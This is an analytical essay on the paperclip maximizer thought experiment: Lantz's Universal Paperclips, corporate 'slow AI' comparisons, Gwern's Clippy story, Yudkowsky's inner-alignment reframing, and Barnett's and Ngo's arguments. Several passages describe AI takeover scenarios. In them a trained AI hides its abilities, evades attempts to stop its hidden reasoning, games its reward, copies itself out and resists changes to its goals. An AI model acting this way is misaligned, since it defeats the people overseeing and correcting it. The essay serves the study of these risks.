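Frank Lantz, who ran the Game Center at New York University, released *Universal Paperclips* on 9 October 2017. It is a browser game of plain text, numbers and buttons in which the player plays the paperclip machine. Lantz had been reading LessWrong and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he wanted a small project to help him learn the programming language JavaScript. He expected to finish in a weekend, but it took nine months.

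An October 2010 Reddit post of LessWrong's page on the paperclip maximizer drew about 450 comments, according to Know Your Meme. Wired reported that Lantz's game, *Universal Paperclips*, had 450,000 players in its first eleven days and that most of them finished it. A later history, the *2017* entry in 50 Years of Text Games, puts the total at two million.

### Playing the machine

The game opens with a counter at zero and a button that makes one paperclip from an inch of wire. The player sets the price of the clips and spends the income from sales on wire, marketing and "AutoClippers", which make clips automatically. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, compares this stage to *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 computer game about a child selling drinks, and thinks the resemblance lulls players into trust. The ">" in front of the welcome message is a small clue that the player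 may not be a human manager, because old computers running DOS showed that symbol when they were ready for a command.

Soon the machine needs more computing power, and its human supervisors allow it only as much as they trust it with. The player earns trust by doing good. Curing male baldness brings 20 points and world peace brings 12, and the player can also cure cancer and fix global warming. These solutions really work, so supervisors who judged the machine by its results would see that it had ended war and cancer, but could not tell that it didn't value peace or health. Bostrom predicted that a machine still too weak to do without people would cooperate in this way.

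The player then releases the "HypnoDrones", flying advertisers that put humanity under the machine's control. Lantz had sent Yudkowsky an early version, and Yudkowsky liked this part. He told Wired that the machine builds the drones but holds them back until it is ready, and that no long war follows because it is too smart to need one. He said this was what you would do if you had no ethics and were "being paid to produce as many paperclips as possible".

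Lantz remarked that "the numbers get really weird once you throw humans under the bus". Money disappears from the game, and the player buys drones and factories with clips. The drones collect matter and draw it into wire, which the factories bend into clips. The available matter is about six octillion grams (6 × 10²⁷), the actual mass of the Earth, so Lantz's machine uses the whole planet, not only its iron.

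A screen from Universal Paperclips reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games shows a player who has made about 98 quadrillion clips and is collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams of matter a second. At that rate, the Earth would last another 39,000 years. But the player keeps buying drones, and the number of clips has to double only 36 times to reach one for every gram of the planet. Another 92 doublings would bring it to about 3 × 10⁵⁵, the most the game's universe can hold.

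To get there, the player sends out probes that copy themselves. Probes work better when the player trusts them with more independence, but some then undergo "value drift" and turn against the paperclip project. Another screen shows 2,385 probes launched and 77.6 octillion descendants, of which 5.9 octillion, about one in thirteen, have drifted. The drifted probes fight the others for the remaining matter. The player, who gave the probes trust in return for results, now has the same problem that the human supervisors had at the start.

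Small rates of drift add up quickly. If cautious probes double each round and never drift, one probe becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. If trusted probes quadruple but 8 percent of them drift each round, one becomes about a million, of which 455,000 are loyal and 593,000 are enemies that copy themselves just as fast. Someone who counted only loyal probes would choose trust every time and end up in a war. Gans argued in the same year that a paperclip AI would refuse to create an agent that might turn on it. Lantz's players go ahead because the expected gain is so large.

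When the matter runs out, the drifters offer to send the player to a parallel universe, where the game begins again with a small advantage. The player can also refuse and turn the probes, factories and other equipment into the last clips. Refusing follows from the thought experiment, since the machine's own parts are more useful as wire once nothing else is left to convert. A strict maximizer that believed the drifters might still accept, since a new universe would yield far more clips than the scrap of the old one.

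Lantz's code can't count the game's last clips one by one, because JavaScript stores whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion and keeps roughly the first sixteen digits of anything larger. Near the end, adding one clip, or even a trillion trillion, leaves the stored total unchanged. Lantz wrote extra code that changes individual digits on the screen so that players can see the count slow down and stop.

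### What players took from it

Lantz thinks that any absorbing game shows people "what it means to be fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Chess players, for example, don't need a reason to want the opponent's king. A Vice writer described a friend who watched the game's universe run out over several hours, grew unexpectedly choked up near the end, and asked, "Hold my hand?"

The players' behavior is a good answer to people who think that nothing clever could pursue anything so stupid. Players plan carefully, and their skill doesn't depend on whether paperclips are worth having. Their behavior is weaker evidence that a mind could want nothing but paperclips, because players have many goals. They take up this one for fun and drop it when they are hungry or have finished.

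The game starts with a business and human supervisors, so most people would conclude that somebody built the machine to make clips and it went too far. That is the instruction reading, but Yudkowsky told Wired that the makers lose control of which goal the machine has. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* draws the lesson that a machine with badly defined goals might not realize it was harming its creators. This doesn't fit the game, where the player knows what the HypnoDrones are for. Schmalzer also blames badly defined rules. Bostrom's 2003 sentence describes a machine that would resist any change to its goal, and Schmalzer turns part of it into a question about who would object to such a humble aim. This makes it a remark about trusting humans.

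In November 2017, Rhizome's review *Bostrom's Basilisk* called the thought experiment a horror story about accumulation. It also expressed doubt that a superintelligence would wipe people out, because anything so intelligent would see the value of minds very different from its own. In the thought experiment, however, the machine would value that difference only if it led to more clips.

According to the review, players have to retrain themselves early on to maximize paperclips instead of wealth. A real company makes paperclips to earn money, and would make staples instead if they were more profitable.

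### Slow AIs

In December 2017 two science fiction writers argued that companies already behave like the machines that technologists fear. Ted Chiang made the case in a BuzzFeed essay, and Charles Stross made it in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Only Stross used the paperclip maximizer. Boing Boing (2017) grouped both writers as people who regard corporations as "slow AIs", a view its own writer shared.

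Elon Musk told Vanity Fair about an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and improves itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Musk's example was about an AI that obeys its instructions literally, but Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, used it to write about greed. He thought technologists found the scenario believable because it resembled their own companies, which try to grow exponentially and destroy their competitors.

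Chiang's argument centers on "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He thought that corporations lacked it, as the strawberry machine does. He conceded that the people who run corporations are presumably capable of insight, but argued that capitalism does not reward them for using it, because it requires them to replace their own idea of what is good with whatever the market decides. One of his examples was Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

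Chiang may be right about why some billionaires believe the story, but that has little bearing on whether a machine with one goal would seize resources. The history only partly fits his suspicion. The Extropians included many libertarians, but in his paperclip email Yudkowsky argued against deferring to superior minds.

Chiang also wrote that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields is not in its own interest. But if the AI's only goal is to grow strawberries, covering the planet with them is in its interest. Insight would not change that goal, just as Gowers's question would not change the paperclip machine's.

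Stross (2017), in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, did not expect anything like a superintelligence soon. He compared the idea to a religion, and said that an AI resembling a human mind would do the equivalent of lying on the sofa watching the Super Bowl. He was interested in the "very old, very slow" AIs that already exist, namely companies. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let people register a company for a fee. A company has goals and legal rights, can replace anyone who works for it, including its chief executive, and can outlive them all.

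Stross applied the idea to Musk's own businesses, calling Tesla a battery maximizer and SpaceX an orbital payload maximizer. He saw revenue as the underlying goal that all companies share. They usually bring it in by pursuing their visible goals, but sometimes they change their surroundings so that money comes to them anyway. Car makers, for example, pay lobbyists to get laws that favor cars over buses and trams.

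Stross argued that companies share this goal because those that don't make money go bust or are bought by bigger ones. A founder may care only about electric cars, but the companies that survive will be those that act as if revenue were their goal. He said the paperclip machine's makers set its goal, which is the instruction reading. His account of companies is closer to the training reading, since selection produces a goal that the founders may never have asked for.

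### How far the comparison goes

Companies and the paperclip maximizer both pursue resources, influence and survival whatever they produce, as instrumental convergence predicts. Both can also keep doing harm that the individuals inside would not choose, which is Chiang's point about insight. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* distinguishes software that fails, as trading software did in the 2010 "flash crash", from software that works properly and maximizes short-term shareholder value. It presents the second as the greater concern, and that is a fair example of outer misalignment.

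The comparison is weaker on what companies maximize. Stross named revenue, but he also said that Musk's companies are designed to maximize the return on shareholders' money, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a firm sells a million clips at 3 cents each, and each costs 2 cents to make. It takes in $30,000 and keeps $10,000. If it cuts the price to 2.5 cents and sells one and a half million, it takes in $37,500 but keeps only $7,500. A revenue maximizer would cut the price, but a profit maximizer would not. Unlike the paperclip machine, real managers hesitate between such aims and also care about their jobs and reputations.

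A company also needs other people. A commenter on the MetaFilter discussion *Dude you broke the future* (2018) pointed out that corporations adapt to customers, competitors and governments, while the paperclip maximizer's objective has no connection to outside feedback. This may be the largest difference between them. The maximizer can go on counting paperclips after everyone has died, but a company's revenue ends with its last customer, so it has no reason to want everyone dead. It may still ruin a river or a country, or damage the climate so slowly that customers hardly react.

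No company has ever had a decisive lead over the rest of the world, and judging by Stross's own figures, companies are far from having one. The typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and under 20 by 2017, largely because companies take one another over.

To find something that looked unstoppable, he had to group car makers with oil companies, road builders and insurers, a combination that by his count kills about one and a quarter million people a year. But that combination has no single goal or plan, and insurers, for example, would be glad of fewer crashes.

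Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to Chiang in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He granted that corporations and future superintelligences will have things in common because both, like evolution, are non-human optimizers. But he warned that taking the comparison too far would be badly misleading.

Regulating Facebook or breaking up a monopoly is a different problem from building a machine that shares our values, and solving one would not solve the other.

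### A model that reads about Clippy

By 2022 AI systems learned from huge amounts of internet text, including years of discussion about paperclip maximizers. Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) builds on this and takes the name of its villain, Clippy, from the old forum joke.

A tired researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment and goes out to the bars. The program, HQU, trains overnight on a huge range of tasks and receives a reward for each. Around three in the morning, it forms the concept of itself as an agent in a world and works out that its reward comes from software that somebody could alter.

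HQU also learns by predicting text, and it reads an old web page about an AI named Clippy that behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on people. The company had filtered politically sensitive terms out of the data, but not "paperclip". To predict what Clippy will say next, HQU imagines being Clippy and notices that their situations match. It assigns a 0.001 percent probability to being Clippy. Later, while reading a review of a paperclip game that spans the universe, it imagines Clippy seizing the computers and raising its own reward. The reward is so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy makes Clippy's plans attractive.

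HQU then starts choosing actions that Clippy would choose, and treats them as evidence that it is Clippy. Suppose it puts the chance of being Clippy at 0.1 percent before it breaks into another computer, which Clippy would do half the time and a safe AI once in ten million times. After the break-in, the odds that it is Clippy are about 5,000 to 1. The reasoning is circular, because HQU could have produced the opposite evidence by leaving the other computer alone.

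Clippy copies itself out, steals cryptocurrency, spreads to a billion devices, and within a month has killed humanity to keep its computers safe. It does all this for its reward and never tries to make paperclips. It knows its makers would call this cheating, but Gwern writes that it "just doesn't care."

In Gwern's story, the paperclip stands for an alien goal that nobody asked for, as in the training reading, but the warning helps cause the disaster. The story also contains outer misalignment, because the company chose the reward. Gwern wrote it to help readers imagine a sudden takeover that used only known effects in neural networks. The takeover depends on a good deal of luck, including a model that improves far more than expected while nobody is watching and has a live connection to the internet. The story can make such a sequence easier to picture, but it doesn't show how likely it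 is.

### Clips in the mail

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2023 that an employee of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had sent thousands of paperclips shaped like OpenAI's logo to its San Francisco office as a prank. The prank was an accusation that OpenAI was carelessly building something that could kill everyone. It had nothing to do with literal obedience, since OpenAI did not make paperclips and nobody had ordered it to. The joke also depends on the absurdity of using stationery to threaten somebody with the end of the world.

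Other writers kept the paperclip as a symbol of greed. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025) brought Stross's comparison to readers interested in AI and education. In February 2026, *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quoted an essay that went further, by Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture. Carr thinks Bostrom's story works better as a fable than as a thought experiment, and that it is really about "people making AIs". In his view, we are the maximizers, and we are using up the world's resources to make AI.

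Carr's version keeps the obsession but doesn't require superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on the orthogonality thesis or on what machines will want. That makes the fable easy to believe, but it only loosely describes the people building AI. They want AI for other reasons, such as profit, cures for diseases or fear that a rival will get there first, and many would lose interest if it stopped serving those purposes, whereas Bostrom's machine wants paperclips for their own sake. Competition could still push people who have doubts into behaving as Carr describes, much as Stross's companies have to chase revenue to survive.

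### A rich world of paperclips

In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun describes the machine as a case of badly specified AI and asks whether its world would be as empty as people suppose. Making paperclips on a cosmic scale would take enormous amounts of steel, which would require mining, space travel, new sources of energy and a great deal of science. Arun suggests that creative work might even need play and art. If the machines ran different software, some would learn to cooperate, and they might develop something like friendship or tribal loyalty. He points out that evolution selected our ancestors only for reproduction, yet they developed music and friendship.

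He does not think this would console us. Humans would be gone, which he calls plainly catastrophic. But he disputes the claim in *Value is Fragile* that a universe of paperclips would contain almost nothing worth having.

Arun's argument depends on whether there is a central authority. Without one, Arun expects natural selection to take over. A machine that put slightly less of its resources into clips and slightly more into copying itself would leave more descendants, and over time clip making would be little more than a remnant. This is the value drift in Lantz's game, described from the drifters' side. Such a world might well be rich, but its wealth would come from the paperclip maximizer having lost.

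With a central controller, the case is much weaker. The controller would do science only while the new knowledge led to more clips than the research used up, and it would have no use for art that did not help. Once it had found the best way to make a clip, it could repeat that method forever, as Yudkowsky argued about minds that never get bored. A superintelligence could also plan ahead and remove music as wasteful, which evolution could not do. Arun allows that some rogue machines would survive, like cancer cells or viruses, because destroying them all would take too many resources. They would last only as long as the controller had better uses for its resources than hunting them down. In the ending of *Universal Paperclips* where the player refuses the drifters' offer, the probes and factories that explored the universe are also turned into wire.

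## Yudkowsky's correction and the renaming, 2018 to 2026

While game designers and critics of capitalism were giving the paperclip new meanings, Yudkowsky was telling people that they had misunderstood the original one. He said so on Harris's podcast in February 2018, and more precisely on Twitter that December. He wrote that the thought experiment concerned the "utter alignment failure" of a superintelligence, which leaves it with a utility function that to us "seems randomly-rolled". The things that score highest per gram under this function happen to be tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip. In this version, there is no factory and nobody asks for paperclips.

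### Why the clips are so small

The clips are tiny because, if the goal counts anything shaped like a paperclip, the machine can make more of them from each gram of material by making them smaller. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine would make molecular faces for the same reason.

Yudkowsky later compared this to shopping. People buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars because they want to have something left for more fun. But he considered the smallness a guess that his argument didn't depend on. The argument would work equally well with giant mechanical clocks or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system, so long as they were worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. When somebody asked him for odds, he said he had never considered the question, but guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources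 on tiny squiggles. He thought the figure might be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

Tiny clips are consistent with both readings of the example, because an owner who ordered as many clips as possible and forgot to set a minimum size might also get clips the size of molecules. The December post differs from the factory story in how the machine got its goal.

### The seventh attempt

Yudkowsky told that part at greater length in an account quoted on LessWrong. He wrote it after Google released its machine-learning software TensorFlow in November 2015, since the account mentions it. In the account, somebody tries to teach a research AI something sensible, perhaps to obey human orders safely, and seems to be succeeding. The AI consists of neural networks, and its makers can't easily read its preferences. It misbehaves now and then, and they fix every problem they notice. Eventually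 it starts behaving well and appears to understand what they want, but it has actually learned enough about people to predict what earns a reward and what they would rather not hear.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI's developers make it larger, and it begins to plot. They stop its first six attempts to develop hidden ways of thinking, but the seventh succeeds. When someone says "slow down", someone else points out that China and Russia have both stolen a copy of the code. The AI conceals some of its new abilities and improves itself until it can remake everything within reach. By then its final goal has developed from something that once concerned a reward counter on a computer chip, "or God knows what". The best way to satisfy that goal might be to turn matter into tiny molecules shaped roughly like paperclips. Yudkowsky concluded that a paperclip maximizer "does not come from a paperclip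 factory AI", and he called the factory version silly and a distortion of the original example.

He warned at the start that predicting the future is hard. A story with twelve steps has only a 28 percent chance of coming true, even if each step is 90 percent likely given the ones before it. But his argument requires only that many different stories end with a goal nobody chose, not that this particular one comes true.

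The account also clarifies "randomly rolled". The research AI's goal depends on the whole history of its training, and looks random to people because they can't trace it. This differs from the stricter idea of a *random utility function* on Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to start and whose pages LessWrong now hosts. There, the function is picked by chance from all the formal possibilities, perhaps with simpler ones more likely. Goertzel's objection that a real AI will not be a random pick from all possible minds therefore does little to weaken this version.

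The claim that the factory story distorts the original is harder to defend. Bostrom published the example in 2003, the same year as Yudkowsky's email, and put the machine in a factory in his 2014 book. The claim holds only if Yudkowsky's version is the original and he meant in 2003 what he later said he meant.

### "False and not valuable"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on Twitter on 27 October 2022 and tied the example to inner alignment. When the familiar lesson about a machine that follows a bad instruction came up, he replied that it was exactly the misunderstanding he was complaining about, and called it "false and not valuable".

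The correction baffled people who had learned the example from Bostrom's book or from popular videos. In January 2023 a LessWrong user asked what was wrong with the example. One person answered that the story teaches little if the danger is just that humans choose a dumb goal. The same person endorsed a related lesson, that an AI that does exactly what it is told needs extremely precise instructions, because it will exploit any gap between people's words and their wishes. Another wondered why Yudkowsky, who had a popular blog and a mission to save the world, had let nearly everybody misread his best-known metaphor for a decade. A third argued that the misreading matters because no one is going to train a machine to make paperclips at any cost, so people who judge the danger of AI by the factory story may dismiss both.

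Yudkowsky's claim that the familiar lesson is false, and not merely different from his own, makes sense if his point was about training. The factory story assumes that people can make a machine adopt whatever goal they state, so their only possible mistake is stating the wrong one. If training does not reliably do that, a company that wanted a paperclip maximizer would probably end up with something else. A commenter on Arbital's paperclip entry similarly wrote that researchers who say an AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" mean that it will have some goal not very near to human preferences, and not necessarily one humans would understand, that would leave the world just as worthless.

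### Squiggles

In September 2020 the LessWrong encyclopedia entry was still titled "Paperclip Maximizer", and its editors credited Bostrom alone. Raymond Arnold, one of LessWrong's developers, later retitled it "Squiggle Maximizer", replaced the paperclips in its description with "molecular squiggles", and changed the credit from Bostrom to Yudkowsky. These edits appear without dates in the revision history on the AI Alignment Forum, which shares the entry.

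Arnold also added a historical note saying that many people took the example to be about an AI instructed to make paperclips, and so about outer alignment, while "the originally intended lesson" was inner alignment failure. In his next edit, he changed this to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" that this was the lesson. This is a considerably weaker claim, since it covers only what Yudkowsky said later, not what was meant in 2003.

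On 5 April 2023 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, softened some of the entry's other claims. Earlier editors had written that any future AI with general ability would destroy us unless it had human values. Greenblatt limited this claim to an AI with full power over the reachable universe, and required only that its values be "sufficiently close" to ours. He also allowed in a footnote that some version of moral realism might hold in practice, meaning roughly that minds might tend toward similar moral views without anyone arranging it.

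The renaming was incomplete. In the April 2023 text of the LessWrong entry, the squiggle maximizer still raises its own intelligence to have more paperclips. The passage on similar thought experiments describes paperclip making as a goal that involves "a very minor human 'value'", which fits paperclips, since people do want them in modest numbers, but not molecular squiggles. The new name also did not catch on. Of the posts that users have filed under the entry since April 2023, at least five have "paperclip" in their titles, the latest from July 2025, and none has "squiggle".

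Several users objected that the editors had merged two ideas. As most people use the phrase, a paperclip maximizer has a goal that somebody chose, so it is not an example of a squiggle maximizer. Both names may go back to one remark in 2003, but a phrase's origin does not determine its current meaning. One critic complained that the change moved old posts under a term their writers had not used and removed the concept they had been discussing from the record. Another thought the paperclip story was good for newcomers, and asked where anybody had argued that molecular squiggles are the most likely outcome.

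The objectors are right that these are two ideas. The new name doesn't separate them properly, because the entry's opening sentence defines a squiggle maximizer as an AI that values something humans would consider almost worthless. A machine whose programmers deliberately gave it the goal of making squiggles would fit that definition. The lesson about training now appears only in Arnold's note. Keeping the old entry and writing a second one would have been clearer.

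### Testing the account

Few early sources bear on Yudkowsky's later account. His email of March 2003 mentions an AI devoted to making paperclips but doesn't explain how it came to be that way. Bostrom's essay attributes the AI's goal to a mistake by the programmers who designed its goal system. Neither text mentions molecules, which appear in Yudkowsky's work in 2008, in the shape of smiling faces.

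Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" in June 2019. They were thinking of a training process that searches for a program with a high score and finds one that itself searches, to pursue its own goal. They called such a program a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Yudkowsky had already written about such programs as "optimization daemons", a name Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace because it made the programs sound too human.

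Yudkowsky therefore had the idea before he had the term "inner alignment". His December 2018 post describes a goal that nobody chose, but doesn't use the term. Calling the 2003 example a case of inner alignment applies a distinction that nobody had drawn yet, and the record from that year lacks the details needed to check whether it fits.

The smiling faces are the best evidence in his favor. They show that by May 2003 he was already interested in how training can produce a worthless goal, though the failure in that example is closer to the outer kind. They can't show what he had in mind when he wrote "paperclips" that March. He evidently thinks a fuller message existed, since he offered money for it in 2023. Perhaps in 2003 he had only a general worry that a very powerful machine might want something worthless, and filled in the cause as he came to understand it better.

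### What better wording can fix

Suppose the owner of the paperclip factory realizes that "as many as possible" is dangerous and rewrites the order. She asks for a million clips, then for a million clips made lawfully, then for whatever she would approve of if she understood the consequences. If the machine is trying to carry out its instructions, each version changes what it does, usually for the better. If its goal is instead to make molecular squiggles, her order only gives it information about what she expects to see, which it can use to keep her happy until it no longer needs her.

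Suppose people state a safe goal nine times out of ten, and training gives the machine the stated goal half the time. If the machine is safe only when both go right, it will be safe in 45 percent of cases. Perfect wording would raise that to 50 percent, and perfect training would raise it to 90. If the two figures were swapped, improving the wording would help more. So people who hold the instruction reading will work on saying what we want, while those who hold the training reading will work on how systems acquire goals and how to find out which goals they have.

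The division isn't strict, because people also use words and examples in training. The maze program that learned to seek red things instead of doors would have learned better from mazes with blue doors. But trainers make this correction by choosing examples, so they have to think of blue doors before the program encounters one.

### Getting your mother out of the building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is one of the best-known arguments about wording. In it, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you are in a wheelchair. You have an "Outcome Pump", a device with a tiny time machine that resets time unless the result you specified occurs. The device can also make some results more likely than others. If it resets time 99 percent of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1 percent of the time when the coin lands tails, the coin will come up tails 99 times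 for every head.

The device can't take instructions in English, so you point it at a photograph of your mother and set it to prefer futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. Suppose a rescue by firefighters, which would take her 30 meters from the center, was at first a thousand times as likely as an explosion that throws her 100 meters. If the device keeps one in a million of the futures with the rescue and one in a hundred of those with the explosion, the explosion ends up ten times as likely as the rescue.

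The pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, but it avoids futures in which anyone presses the button, so a burning beam falls on you as you reach for it.

You could forbid explosions, but then your mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Each patch adds one more of your judgments to the wish, and there seems to be no end to them. You care about her health and her state of mind, and you would rather the family dog didn't die saving her, though you would accept that if necessary. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe. A safe genie would have to share all your standards for judging outcomes, and with such a genie you would not need to make a wish.

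### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that language models had weakened this older case for alarm. Restating his argument a year later, he wrote that many people there around 2015 had expected engineers to give a general AI a definite goal, perhaps as a utility function written in a programming language. They thought the goal would be subtly wrong and the machine would follow it to its logical extreme. One of his examples was an AI that is told in English to make as many paperclips as it can and takes the instruction much too literally.

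Barnett thought that language models were already general AIs and that they don't behave like this. He claimed that they usually *do* what the user meant, which is a stronger claim than that they understand English, as everybody expected a superintelligence to. He had also argued in 2023 that people can ask a model such as GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get answers about as sensible as a person's. If so, the long list of judgments that no one could write out for the Outcome Pump now exists in a usable form. A pump that used such a model to grade each future would reject the exploding building and the broken neck without anybody having to think of them beforehand.

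That is a real change, because in 2007 nobody could have built such a judge, and many people arguing about AI risk took its absence for granted. Barnett later admitted that he had worded the original post carelessly and that people had predictably taken him to mean that Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected superintelligences not to understand human values.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky put a note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* rejecting that interpretation. He pointed out that the example is about the *algorithmic complexity* of human values, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of them, and not about an AI. That length matters for AI because it is how much information somebody has to get into what a superintelligence wants. It doesn't indicate what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

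The essay supports his account. Its pump understands nothing, and the safe genie at the end shares your standards rather than just knowing them. But the essay also contains the line "You failed to ask for what you really wanted", which describes a failure of specification. Readers who came to the paperclip maximizer from that essay would naturally have seen it as another wish that went wrong.

Yudkowsky's reply is essentially the old distinction between knowing human values and caring about them. A model may understand human values very well because it needed to in order to predict human writing, and the system may still pursue something else. One would expect its good behavior today if it cared about people, but also if it had learned which answers earn approval and could not do better by other means.

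Using the model only as a judge avoids part of this problem but creates another. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one terrible future in a million. A planner that considers a thousand terrible futures will probably never encounter such a mistake, but one that considers a trillion will encounter about a million, and if any of these gets a higher grade than every good future, the planner will choose it. Arbital calls this tendency to end up at the extremes of a rule *edge instantiation*. Barnett's observation about ordinary requests is little evidence about this tendency, because ordinary requests involve far less searching.

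Barnett makes a strong case about the story most people know. He describes the factory passage in Bostrom's book fairly well, but not Yudkowsky's smiling faces example, in which the AI's goal came from training. A machine that wrecks the world by misreading an order looks less plausible now than it did in 2015. But if one accepts Yudkowsky's correction, the paperclip example never depended on such a machine, so a model that reads orders sensibly doesn't count against it. People who accept the correction can no longer take much comfort from an AI that does as people ask, and they have to say what else they would count as evidence about its goals.

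## Why a trained machine might want something worthless

Training can easily leave a machine with a goal slightly off target, like the maze program that sought red things instead of doors. The training reading needs a further explanation, because a squiggle maximizer's goal has nothing in common with what its trainers wanted. Some people think learning itself pushes intelligent systems toward very simple goals. Others think a nearly correct goal is enough for disaster, because a sufficiently powerful machine will find the places where the goal is wrong.

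### Compression

In July 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo posted a case for squiggle maximizers on LessWrong. He accepted Yudkowsky's correction and treated the example as inner misalignment. He called the post the version of Yudkowsky's argument he wished he had known a few years earlier, but he did not claim that he endorsed it or that Yudkowsky would. Yudkowsky, however, wrote in a LessWrong comment that he does not see a clear division between inner and outer alignment.

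Ngo's first premise is that a system becomes more intelligent by compressing what it knows. He thinks of intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns, and a pattern takes less space to store than the data it describes. Someone who times falling stones, for example, can replace a table of a thousand distances with the formula 4.9 × t². Hutter, who devised AIXI, has long promoted this idea and created a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks the success of systems that learn by predicting raw data vindicates the idea.

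The second premise is that the simplest goals look like filling space with one small pattern. A world of ten boxes, each either empty or holding a squiggle, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible arrangements. A goal that depends on how the boxes fit together might need a separate score for every arrangement. If each box counts on its own, ten scores are enough, and if all the boxes count equally, one is enough. Ngo calls a goal *decomposable* if an agent can evaluate it by judging the parts separately and adding up the results. An agent could check a speck of matter a few atoms wide for a molecule of a certain shape, but not for freedom or justice.

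The simplest goals are also broad, because any limit on where a goal applies makes it more complicated. "Squiggles in boxes three to seven" takes more words than "squiggles". If intelligence keeps compressing an agent's goals along with its beliefs, the goals should drift toward producing one tiny pattern everywhere.

Ngo saw a hint of this in people. Hedonic utilitarians think only pleasure is good in itself, and some conclude that the best future would be full of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He thought sympathy for this view rose with intelligence and found that somewhat worrying. Commenters replied that few philosophers hold the pure view, and that little can be inferred about a superintelligence from the small differences in intelligence between humans. Ngo agreed that most people who claim to hold the view are not fully committed, but still found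 it striking that they care about hedonium at all.

### Does a shorter description change the goal?

Several readers objected that good compression preserves what it compresses. One imagined a simple AI whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. As it becomes cleverer, it learns to describe the goal more briefly as "pick an even number", but it still picks the same numbers. In the same way, a machine that wanted people to flourish might find a compact way to represent flourishing and go on wanting it.

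Ngo answered that a goal does not always translate so cleanly into a new understanding of the world. Suppose somebody who believes the Earth is flat wants to reach its edge, and then learns that it is round. To keep exactly the same goal, this person would have to keep imagining a flat world with its own physics. It is more natural to adopt a similar goal that is simple in the new picture, such as going into space or reaching the poles. In a milder case, a person who cares about "air" and then learns that it is 78 percent nitrogen, 21 percent oxygen and about 1 percent argon has to decide whether to care about slightly different mixtures, and might end up caring about gases in general.

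He also doubted that goals and beliefs are separate enough for compression to affect only beliefs. Wanting something is often much like believing it would be good, and conflicting goals cause an agent trouble just as conflicting beliefs do.

Ngo's examples show that learning can change a goal, which is more than his critics allowed, but the examples don't show that learning moves goals toward squiggles. The disappointed flat-earther now wants to go into space, which is still a goal that people can care about. Getting from there to molecular shapes would take many more changes, each favoring the simpler option, and the examples give no reason to expect that every change would.

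Another commenter pointed out that more capable minds seem to want more complicated things. A dog's goals are more complex than a single-celled animal's, and ours are more complex than a dog's. Compressing ideas leaves room for more of them. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, probably has a more compact grasp of calculus than most people, but he also wants to prove theorems that most people could not understand.

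In a follow-up post, Ngo conceded part of this. Compressing knowledge too much makes it slow to use. One could in theory derive all of chemistry from the basic laws of physics, but a chemist in a hurry is better off remembering some chemistry. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory still remembers the facts about individual animals that the theory explains, and ends up with better-organized and probably more knowledge. Ngo said this made his first premise much less plausible, and replaced it with the claim that intelligence makes ideas more *systematic*, with details arranged under a few basic principles. He thought goals would also become more systematic, because an agent keeps meeting cases its goals don't cover and needs some principle for settling them.

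What counts as simple also depends on the concepts a system already has. "Cat" is a short word in English, but a language without it would need a long description of whiskers, claws and habits. A critic of Ngo's post argued that he had confused goals that are short in the machine's own terms with goals that look simple to us. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) notes that if the probability of a goal depends on the length of its shortest description, choosing a different language for the descriptions can make almost any given goal as likely or as unlikely as one likes. An AI that has learned from human writing might have very short descriptions for kindness and honesty, and a long one for some particular squiggle.

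Ngo himself raised the objection that seems most damaging. An AI that can foresee its goals changing will try to prevent it, for the same reason the paperclip machine refuses to switch to staples. It might even accept being less intelligent to keep its goals. Ngo found this compelling enough to ask what an ideal agent would look like if it valued keeping its goals as much as simplicity. He noted that the objection mainly counts against squiggles and does little to rule out other bad goals. An AI that wanted something moderately wrong early on would protect that goal too.

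### One point for each thing

In the discussion under Ngo's post, Yudkowsky guessed, at Ngo's prompting, that the chance of tiny squiggles was one in four. He allowed a margin of up to a factor of a hundred either way. Applied to the odds, that margin puts the probability anywhere from about 1 in 300 to 97 in 100, so he was evidently not relying much on the guess.

He expects tiny things because a goal of counting objects rewards getting more of them from the same material. This reasoning doesn't depend on compression. It holds even if each additional thing is worth less than the one before, as long as it is worth something, because the total still rises.

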